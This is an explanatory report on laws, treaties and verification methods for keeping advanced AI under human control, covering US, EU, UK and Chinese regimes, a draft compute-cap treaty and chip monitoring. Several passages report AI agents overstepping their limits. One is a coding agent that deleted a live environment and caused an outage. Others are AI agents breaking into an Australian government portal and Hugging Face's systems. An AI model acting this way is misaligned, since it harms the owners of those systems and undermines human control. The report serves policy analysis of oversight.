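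Oversight bodies also need members who do not owe their jobs to the people they oversee. Staggered terms help most when one president cannot appoint a majority. If one seat on a commission becomes vacant each year, a president who serves four years fills four seats, which is a majority of seven but not of nine. Staggered terms give no protection if the president can dismiss members at will.

Lawmakers could apply a similar idea to companies by requiring the largest developers to accept one or two directors or trustees chosen by an outside body, such as a court. These appointees should remain a minority so that a government cannot use them to take over the company, but they could still see internal documents and alert a regulator.

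An expiry date makes it easier for Congress to end a power that the president wants to keep. To repeal such a power, Congress normally needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If the power expires after two years, a simple majority in either chamber can end it by refusing to renew it. Legislatures often renew such powers out of habit, as Congress has repeatedly done with the surveillance law known as Section 702, so renewal should require a public report on how officials used the power.

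Limits on the government's own use of AI matter most for preventing a coup. Sanders recounts that Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, has predicted an AI surveillance state in which "citizens will be on their best behavior". A statute could forbid the use of AI to track people without individual suspicion and a warrant. It could also require police and military AI systems to refuse orders that a human officer would have to refuse, and require independent auditors to check those systems for secret loyalties before use and after every update.

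Davidson and colleagues also recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which makes it harder for one developer to compromise all of those systems. The law should also require a minimum number of human officers to confirm any order to use force at home, each with the right to refuse. An agency should be free to end a contract with a supplier that refuses a particular use, but not to declare the supplier a security threat for that reason alone.

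## Extending control across borders

A country with every safeguard described so far can still be exposed to an AI system trained or run abroad. Its government can ask other governments to hold back too, but they may refuse even if they agree that a race is dangerous, because they fear being the only ones to slow down.

### Why states race

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to hold back from building more powerful AI. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

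| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state does best if both hold back and worst if it holds back alone. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, A expects 3*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* from racing, so holding back is better only if *q* is more than one half. Two states that distrust each other can therefore end up in a race that neither wants. Verification, or checking that states do what they promised, can prevent this by giving each side good reason to think the other is more likely to hold back.

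It is not enough if a state would rather win the race than share restraint. Let the value of racing alone be *W* instead of 2, with *W* greater than 3. Racing is then better whatever the other side does. An agreement can survive only if cheats are likely to be caught and the other side responds. If a cheat is caught with probability *d* and both sides then race, cheating is worth *W*(1 − *d*) + *d*. This is less than 3 only if

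*d* > (*W* − 3)/(*W* − 1)

Inspectors need to catch one cheat in three when *W* = 4, 78 percent when *W* = 10, and 98 percent when *W* = 100. They also need to catch a state before it gains a decisive lead, because catching it afterward changes nothing.

Much therefore depends on how highly governments value winning. A president who believes that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" sets *W* very high. A president who expects to lose control of the winning system may set it below 3, and then needs only reassurance about the other side. The numbers are invented, and real races involve more than two states. Still, evidence about whether anyone could control such a system may matter as much to diplomacy as better inspections.

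### Agreements and forums by December 2026

| Agreement or body | Does it bind anyone? | Does it address loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Yes, states that ratify it, once it is in force | Not by name |
| UN scientific panel | No | Yes, in its assessment of the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No | States can discuss it, but there are no rules |
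| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | The announcements mention only "risks" and "incidents" |
| US-China understanding on military AI | No | Only through human involvement in military decisions |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members. The United States signed it in 2024, but China did not take part in the negotiations. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2026), a British minister called the convention the world's first international agreement on AI.

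The convention covers AI systems used by public authorities and by companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can apply the convention's obligations or address the risks by other means. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention therefore does not cover much of the work that could lead to a loss of control, but it does require each party to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban.

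The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who assess evidence but do not prescribe policy, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Governments can ignore findings such as the panel's warning after the OpenAI break-ins, but a shared account of the danger could make them value winning less.

The United States and China have made more progress in bilateral talks. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "Super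 Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. This difference matters little for a dialogue, but a binding agreement would need a single definition.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the US-China incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

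Governments can also use the channel to share only what they know. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover that its model had entered an Australian government portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing during that time. The channel therefore needs a domestic rule requiring developers to tell their own government quickly when an agent enters a foreign system.

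Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

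AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the understanding first in terms of "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". An autonomous drone that attacks a single vehicle would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Requiring humans to be "involved" is also a weak standard, since an officer with twenty seconds to approve a target still counts as involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

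### China's rules and export controls

China's official documents emphasize human control more than the US-China statements do. Ethical norms that a government committee issued in 2021 give people the right to stop an AI system at any time and require that AI always remain under human control. The national AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, lists loss of control among the risks of AI. It recommends that people keep the final decision and be able to interrupt a system in an emergency. Both documents are guidance, so companies face no penalty under either for ignoring them.

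China's 2023 measures on generative AI are binding, but they regulate only services offered to the public in mainland China. Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt, so the measures would not cover an internal research model like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in. This leaves internal use unregulated in much the same way as in the EU.

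On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. In June the US government, by contrast, treated remote use of Anthropic's models as an export.

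The Chinese draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

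Export controls limit who can obtain a technology but do not ensure that its developer can control it. A Chinese laboratory could use a restricted model to train a more powerful one without exporting anything. American chip controls have the same limitation. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own supply chain, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, a future treaty will have to provide for monitoring Chinese chip factories as well as foreign ones.

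### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a treaty establishing a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft is meant for a coalition led by the United States and China.

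The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could go ahead under monitoring. Leading developers passed the upper limit years ago, so the treaty would stop them from training new frontier models by current methods. People could still use existing models.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to declare their chips and keep them at a monitored site. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take four years to reach 10^24 operations, so a cluster below the limit would be of little use for a banned training run. But it could pass 10^22 operations in about 15 days, so someone with a small cluster could, without inspectors knowing, carry out training that should be monitored.

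Because developers keep finding ways to build more capable AI with the same amount of computation, the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This is the most intrusive part of the proposal, and it is also the hardest to enforce because inspectors can count chips, but a better training method may exist only in a researcher's notes. A broad ban could also prohibit work that makes ordinary AI cheaper, or deter research that would make AI safer.

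Inspectors could visit declared sites and demand access to suspected secret ones, using leads from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. If a state broke the rules, the others could begin with measures such as trade restrictions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or attack its data centres.

That last step is the draft's greatest weakness. A threat to bomb a data centre in China or the United States is either not credible or could start a war between nuclear powers. International law also generally forbids using force except in self-defence or with the approval of the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. A more realistic threat is that the others would stop holding back too. In the payoff table, this threat works if inspectors detect cheating early and *W* is not too high.

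The draft describes its thresholds as best guesses that need further study, and its commentary says several agreements will probably cover different parts of the plan. Separate agreements are sensible because states could agree on counting chips long before they agree on banning research. States would also have to decide who may change the thresholds. An international technical body could tighten them faster than national parliaments, but voters would have little say in its decisions. Parliaments could let the body make changes that lapse after a year unless states approve them.

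### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

| What inspectors check | Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Records from factories, sellers and customs | Usable now | Smuggling and chips already sold |
| Chip location | Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | Early use | An owner can disconnect the chip |
| Large data centres | Satellite images and power records | Usable now | Small sites, and no view of what the chips are doing |
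| A declared training run | Examining logs and repeating parts of the run | Logs now; repetition still research | Trade secrets and undeclared chips |
| All work on a chip | Tamper-resistant hardware that records its use | Research | Existing chips would need replacing or modifying |

The most advanced chips are a good place to start because few companies can make them. Inspectors can compare factory output with sales records and then count the chips in each data centre. But even a small gap matters. If a country has five million H100s and inspectors account for 99.9 percent of them, the missing 5,000 could complete a run of 10^24 operations in less than five days at half their peak speed.

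Timing can help locate a chip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds, the signal's round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in Beijing. A slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, because the network may have caused the delay. Inspectors also need to know that the reply came from the chip they are checking. Nvidia announced location software in December 2025, but its customers choose whether to use it.

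Satellites can spot large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A thousand need only 1.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary industrial building, yet they could reach the draft treaty's upper limit on computation in 23 days. Satellites would therefore be much more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one.

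**Training runs.** Knowing where chips are does not show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could require a developer to save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals during training, along with the data used between copies. They would then pick intervals at random, repeat the training on their own computers, and compare the results. If the records for a tenth of the intervals were false, checking 30 would have a 96 percent chance of revealing at least one.

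Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors who repeat an honest developer's run may not get exactly the same result, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off cheating as a rounding difference. The inspectors would also handle the developer's most valuable secrets. Researchers are working on ways to check a run without seeing the model or the data, but states cannot yet rely on these methods for a treaty between rivals.

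Governments could begin with what already works: records of chip sales, visits to large data centres, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. These would probably catch a large, long-running violation, but they would be much less reliable at detecting a small cluster that uses efficient methods. According to the Cabinet Office, the British government promised in October 2026 to support the emerging field of AI verification, but left the details for later.

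### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear safeguards also depend on a scarce physical input. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure stocks of uranium and plutonium, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with each country's declarations. The non-proliferation treaty leaves some technical details to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA, and the institute's draft suggests doing the same for AI.

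The IAEA also sets specific goals for timely detection. For unirradiated highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect the loss of an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly what a bomb might require, within about a month. An AI agency could set a similar goal based on how quickly a given number of missing chips could complete a banned training run. It would have 23 days to detect the loss of 1,000 H100s but less than six hours for 100,000, which would require continuous monitoring instead of monthly visits.

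Cold War arms control offers a precedent for inspections between rivals. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The United States and China could use a similar arrangement for chip factories.

The comparison with nuclear controls is weaker in other respects. Hospitals and banks use the same chips as AI laboratories, whereas highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses. Inspectors can find radioactive traces long after nuclear work has ended, but a training run leaves no such trace outside the computers. A thief can copy model weights in hours, which is impossible with plutonium. The physics of a bomb does not change, but better software keeps reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability.

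An AI treaty would also need a different political bargain from the non-proliferation treaty, which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and mainly restricts everyone else. Letting the leading AI developers continue unrestricted would leave the main danger in place, so the treaty would have to restrict the United States and China first.

### The case for an international moratorium

On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated whether Britain should seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened the debate, argued that companies race because their competitors do, and that no country has an interest in losing control of its infrastructure or weapons. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international regulation "our only hope", though he admitted they would be hard to agree on and even harder to enforce.

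Hunt pointed out that states reached nuclear agreements during the Cold War, and that more than 98 percent of nations have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also cited the committee led by Mary Warnock, which proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos at a time when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. The Warnock example is a good reply to people who want to wait until superintelligence is closer, because a limit is easier to accept before anyone depends on crossing it. But the Warnock rule governed research in one country, and obeying it carried no military risk.

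The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, began with far fewer members and reached universal ratification in 2009. Lord Clement-Jones cited the treaty but mistakenly said that every country had signed it within two years. Its growth is still encouraging, although states had substitutes for the chemicals they gave up, which made restraint easier than it would be for AI.

Several peers thought the plan would not work. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, thought a moratorium could not be enforced. He supported Baroness Harding's proposal for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, and wanted the government to consult on a legal duty for companies to open their models to safety tests. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President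 Trump's government would be more likely to obstruct one than to help. Trump's rejection of global rules in November supports her forecast, although his government has since agreed to talk to China about AI risks.

Lord Markham made the strongest case against a moratorium. He argued that North Korea obtained nuclear weapons even though they need large, visible facilities, and that superintelligence would be easier to hide. He also thought the first to build it would probably take everything, so he feared that a one-sided moratorium would restrain the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda went ahead.

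Markham's argument is convincing against a one-sided moratorium, but Hunt was asking for an international one. Markham also underestimates the resources needed to train a leading model. Training one still takes many thousands of advanced chips, which al-Qaeda could hardly assemble, and a treaty restricting chip sales would make that harder. A small state or group is more likely to steal a powerful model than to train one, and stopping the leading laboratories from building more powerful models would limit what it could steal. But if training becomes much cheaper, Markham's objection will become stronger, because inspectors would have to find smaller clusters.

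The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not commit the government to seeking a moratorium. She favoured regulating most AI at the point of use, and pointed to the AI Security Institute's tests of more than 30 models and its work on the science of testing with a network of ten countries. Shared tests do not restrain anyone, though they could help states agree on what counts as dangerous.

Britain could propose a moratorium that takes effect only when the United States and China have both joined and inspectors can account for most of their advanced chips, so that it would not have to hold back alone. Until then, governments could exchange chip records, try out inspections at a few data centres and practise using the incident channel. None of this would require a country to give up its lead, and each step would help governments judge whether they could trust their rivals to hold back.

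## Why the legal framework is still immature

No major government has all the powers and duties that the previous sections describe. The first table separates what is binding in December 2026 from what is postponed, proposed or voluntary. The second applies the five questions to each regime.

| Regime | Binding now | Postponed, proposed or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Bans on some uses; duties for general-purpose models; powers to fine developers and withdraw models | High-risk duties wait until 2027 and 2028; the code of practice is voluntary |
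| US federal government | Export, procurement and computer crime law, none of it written for controlling AI | The White House accord is voluntary; the FRONTIER Act and other bills are pending |
| California and New York | California's SB 53, since January 2026 | New York's RAISE Act starts in January 2027 |
| UK | Data protection and sector rules, but no law for frontier developers | Ministers have proposed powers to inspect developers and remove suppliers |
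| China | Measures on generative AI services for the public | Ethical norms and the safety framework are guidance; the new export controls are a draft |

| Regime | Authority | Information | Ability | Duty | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Mostly developers' reports and answers | Small staff; orders cover only the EU market | Developers must assess risk but set their own limits | Commission can change some thresholds; the rest needs a new law |
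| US federal government | Improvised from export law | Voluntary access, under secret criteria | Two models went offline within a day in June | None specific to controlling AI | President can change policy alone; Congress must overcome his veto |
| California and New York | Fines, but no stop power | Published frameworks and incident reports | Neither state can order a shutdown | Developers must follow their own frameworks | Legislatures can amend, unless Congress overrides them |
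| UK | None over frontier developers yet | Tests that developers agree to | Depends on foreign companies | None for frontier developers | Parliament can act if the government lets it |
| China | Regulators can suspend a public service | Security assessments and filings for some public services | Strong over services at home | None for purely internal models | Government can change the rules, but voters cannot replace the government |

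The US government has shown the greatest ability to stop a model, but its legal basis for doing so is one of the weakest. The EU has the most complete rules, but its duties for systems that decide on loans, jobs and benefits do not apply yet.

### The EU's postponed duties and missing standards

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including its rules on human oversight, were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

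The regulation's preamble attributes the problem to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The lack of authorities also affects rules that already apply. National enforcement cannot start until a member state has set up its authority (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so authorities assume it complies with the legal duty the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. This presumption applies only after the European Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

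In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline. The European Parliament's research service gives the next deadline as August 2025, while a timeline on the Council of the EU's website gives August 2026. Only one of the standards was ready even by the later date.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard for AI providers' quality management, including governance and documentation. The standard has applied since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list from July, shows the standard on human oversight as still in development, along with those on risk management, logging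 and cybersecurity. The same list includes a finished standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. A bank that wants to know how well its loan officers must catch errors will have to wait for the human oversight standard.

To save time, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation then go into the next edition, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If someone spots a gap in the draft on human oversight, the first edition may therefore still contain it.

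The public also has trouble following how the EU's AI standards are developed. On 27 November the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make this process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She has a good case, because the standards being drafted will determine much of what "effective" oversight means in practice.

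By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to the code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

The Commission originally wanted the high-risk duties to start once the standards and other guidance were ready, or by a final date at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, which was wise, because otherwise a committee that finished its work late could have delayed the law. But if the standard on human oversight is still missing in the summer of 2027, companies can make the same case for another postponement.

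The new dates also leave a gap for older systems. If a vendor first sells a loan-scoring system in the EU in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This protects companies that bought in good faith, but it also gives vendors a reason to release early and then avoid major improvements.

The Omnibus has weakened the Act's general duty to train staff. Companies must now "take measures to support" their employees' understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

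### A danger without an agreed measure

In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given the routine task of fixing a bug. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live environment and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on which text's definition is used. It would probably count under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and might count under the EU code. It probably would not count under the *International AI Safety Report 2026* or the scale from Apollo Research, because both set a much higher threshold. Bollinger and colleagues complicate the question further by noting that the system was working as designed.

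Courts can apply a vague term like "reasonable care" because lawyers can learn roughly what it requires from thousands of decided cases. There is no comparable case law on "loss of control". Other terms in AI law, such as "fairness", have a similar problem. Curl and Rozenshtein cite at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which a system cannot satisfy at the same time.

Lawmakers can write precise rules quickly when they understand a harm. The Omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The Omnibus's preamble explains which images count as realistic, what a provider's safeguards must achieve, and how the ban applies to cartoons and medical images. The drafters of the ban knew who had been harmed and how, whereas drafters of rules on loss of control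 have few incidents to work from and disagree about which ones count as loss of control.

### Slow statutes and slower standards

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament and the member states added the chapter on general-purpose models later, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Even at fourfold, it would have grown about 90 times in the 39 months between the proposal and publication:

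4^(39/12) ≈ 90

The standards have taken even longer. The first one with legal effect came 41 months after the Commission's first request. The EU passed the Omnibus less than eight months after the Commission proposed it, but postponing duties, as the Omnibus does, is easier than writing them.

Some of this time is well spent, because a legislature has to hear from the people a law will affect. The remedy is to put lasting duties, such as reporting a break-in, in the statute and let a regulator update the numbers, as the EU does with its computation threshold.

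### Regulators who must ask the developers

In November 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission apparently lacked good information of its own on the number of incidents, since it had to ask the companies.

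Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups and researchers such as Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results. These checks require specialists, and the Commission's evaluation unit is small.

Cloud companies could be a second source of information. Bollinger and colleagues point out that frontier models run through a few cloud providers, so an agent that needs such a model leaves traces in network traffic and bills. Checking these traces would miss an agent that runs entirely on its owner's computers. The cloud providers are also not neutral, since Amazon and Google both hold shares in Anthropic. Bollinger and colleagues consider steady funding from outside the industry the most useful step towards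 independent monitoring.

### Reversals of policy

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026 he issued an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their models. By then his administration also wanted information about the laboratories' work, but it had given up an existing legal means of getting some of it.

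California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement. It still uses a computation threshold, so his earlier objection applies to it too.

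The federal government has also tried to override the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also have written existing federal programmes into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

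A single national rule would spare companies the cost of complying with many state laws, which is a fair reason to override those laws once an equally strong federal law exists. Without such a federal law, a three-year override would remove SB 53 and leave little in its place. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order alone cannot override state laws, but Congress can, and so can an agency that Congress has authorized to do so.

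In Britain, the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won the election, but more than two years later its government has not introduced a bill to create them. The inspection powers that ministers proposed in October 2026 would fulfil part of the promise.

Fear of falling behind explains some of these decisions. Trump's December order presents state regulation as an obstacle to winning the AI race. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement, lists the EU's Omnibus among ten packages to simplify EU law. The late standards were also a real problem, so it is hard to tell how much the wish to compete influenced the EU's decision.

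Voters must be able to change the rules, so reversals are not always a fault. But so little US AI policy is in statute that a new president can discard nearly all of it in a day. The next change may come from Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, although Trump can still veto their bills. According to voter surveys that Uuk cites from the Financial Times, they won partly because of concerns about AI and data centres.

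Companies have learned that delaying compliance can be to their advantage. A vendor that prepared for the EU's August 2026 deadline spent money that its competitors could put off spending for 16 months.

### More than 1,200 bills

Legislatures have passed many AI laws, but these laws still leave gaps. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and about one in eight became law. Most of these laws would do nothing about an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers.

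Curl and Rozenshtein report that more than half of US states have laws on deceptive AI content in election campaigns, and nearly all have laws on fake intimate images. Only a handful, including California and New York, have passed laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. Even a law in force may not last, since federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California on free speech grounds.

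These laws may still work well for their own purposes. A law on fake intimate images, for example, can help victims without addressing superintelligence. But the number of statutes is poor evidence of whether they keep humans in control of AI. It would be more useful to count how many of the five questions a state's laws answer for a given system.

### Is existing law enough?

Some lawyers and governments think that ordinary law is mostly enough to govern AI, and some evidence supports them. Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (May 2026) finds that most enforcement against AI in Europe still relies on data protection, consumer and competition law. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision, including access to trade secrets where necessary. An applicant who is refused a loan because of a secret score can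 already use that right, without waiting for December 2027.

Existing law works best when an identifiable company has harmed an identifiable person. It did little about the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. Chambers calls the liability rules for autonomous systems "only partly adequate" and describes unexpected behaviour among interacting agents as a key gap. Export law stopped Anthropic's models, but without public reasons or a prior hearing.

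Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and allowed more time. She may be right about the burden on a small medical software company. But the same law can still require too little of a frontier laboratory, so her criticism does not show that the framework is mature.

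Others worry that early rules will preserve early mistakes. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge wrote that a technology is easy to control while it is new, but hard to control by the time people know its effects. The AI Act gives this worry some support. The EU had to use the Omnibus to rewrite the Act's definition of a "safety component" because the original was too unclear for companies to tell whether their systems were high-risk. However, it did so before the duties applied.

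The risk of an early mistake is greatest for rules that depend on a forecast, such as a fixed computation threshold or a technical standard that companies build their products around. Duties to keep logs, report security breaches and protect whistleblowers depend much less on what the next model looks like, so legislatures worried about that risk can start with them.

### What civil aviation has that AI law lacks

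American civil aviation took decades to build the safeguards that AI law is missing.

| Safeguard | US civil aviation | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First general law | 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight | AI Act in the EU, 2024; none from the US Congress |
| Approval before use | First certificate for an aircraft type, 1927 | None for frontier models |
| International rules | Chicago Convention, 1944 | Council of Europe convention, with wide exceptions |
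| Independent investigation of accidents | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), 1967; fully independent in 1975 | No dedicated body |
| Confidential reports of near misses | National system, 1976 | Some companies publish cases voluntarily |

AI law is not late by these dates. The EU passed a general AI law less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The aviation industry supported the 1926 law because manufacturers thought fear of crashes was keeping customers away. Some AI companies now ask for regulation too, though they disagree about how strict it should be.

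No regime in the table requires the authorities to approve a frontier model before it is used, whereas an airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the authorities have certified it. Among the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, the new rules on outside assessment currently cover only biometric systems, such as face recognition, so the provider of a loan-scoring system will assess its own product.

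**Independent investigation.** The 1926 law required the Commerce Department to investigate crashes, although the department also promoted aviation and ran the navigation aids. After a crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, a Senate committee criticised the department's role in the crash. Aviation policy also had reversals. Congress set up an independent Air Safety Board in 1938, but the government abolished it two years later.

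AI law does not yet provide for an independent accident investigation board. The main technical report on the Hugging Face break-in came from OpenAI itself. An outside investigator can reach broader conclusions than a company or a court. After an accident involving a self-driving Uber car, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, but the US National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight. The board could investigate because the accident happened on a road.

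A mature legal framework does not guarantee safety. The US aviation regulator left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff, so it too depended on the developer. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. But the regulator grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months, while investigators in several countries worked out what had gone wrong.

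The comparison with aviation is weakest on learning from accidents. Aviation became safer partly because each crash did limited damage and investigators could study the wreckage. Bollinger and colleagues warn that regulators cannot rely on learning this way if a loss of control over AI is irreversible. AI law therefore needs to require near-miss reports and approval before use at an earlier stage of its development than aviation law did.

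A legislature could create an AI incident investigator without first agreeing on a threshold or a definition of superintelligence. The investigator would need the right to obtain logs, examine the model and interview staff. It should publish its findings but not punish anyone. American law generally keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, and similar protection would give AI developers less reason to hide the cause of a failure.
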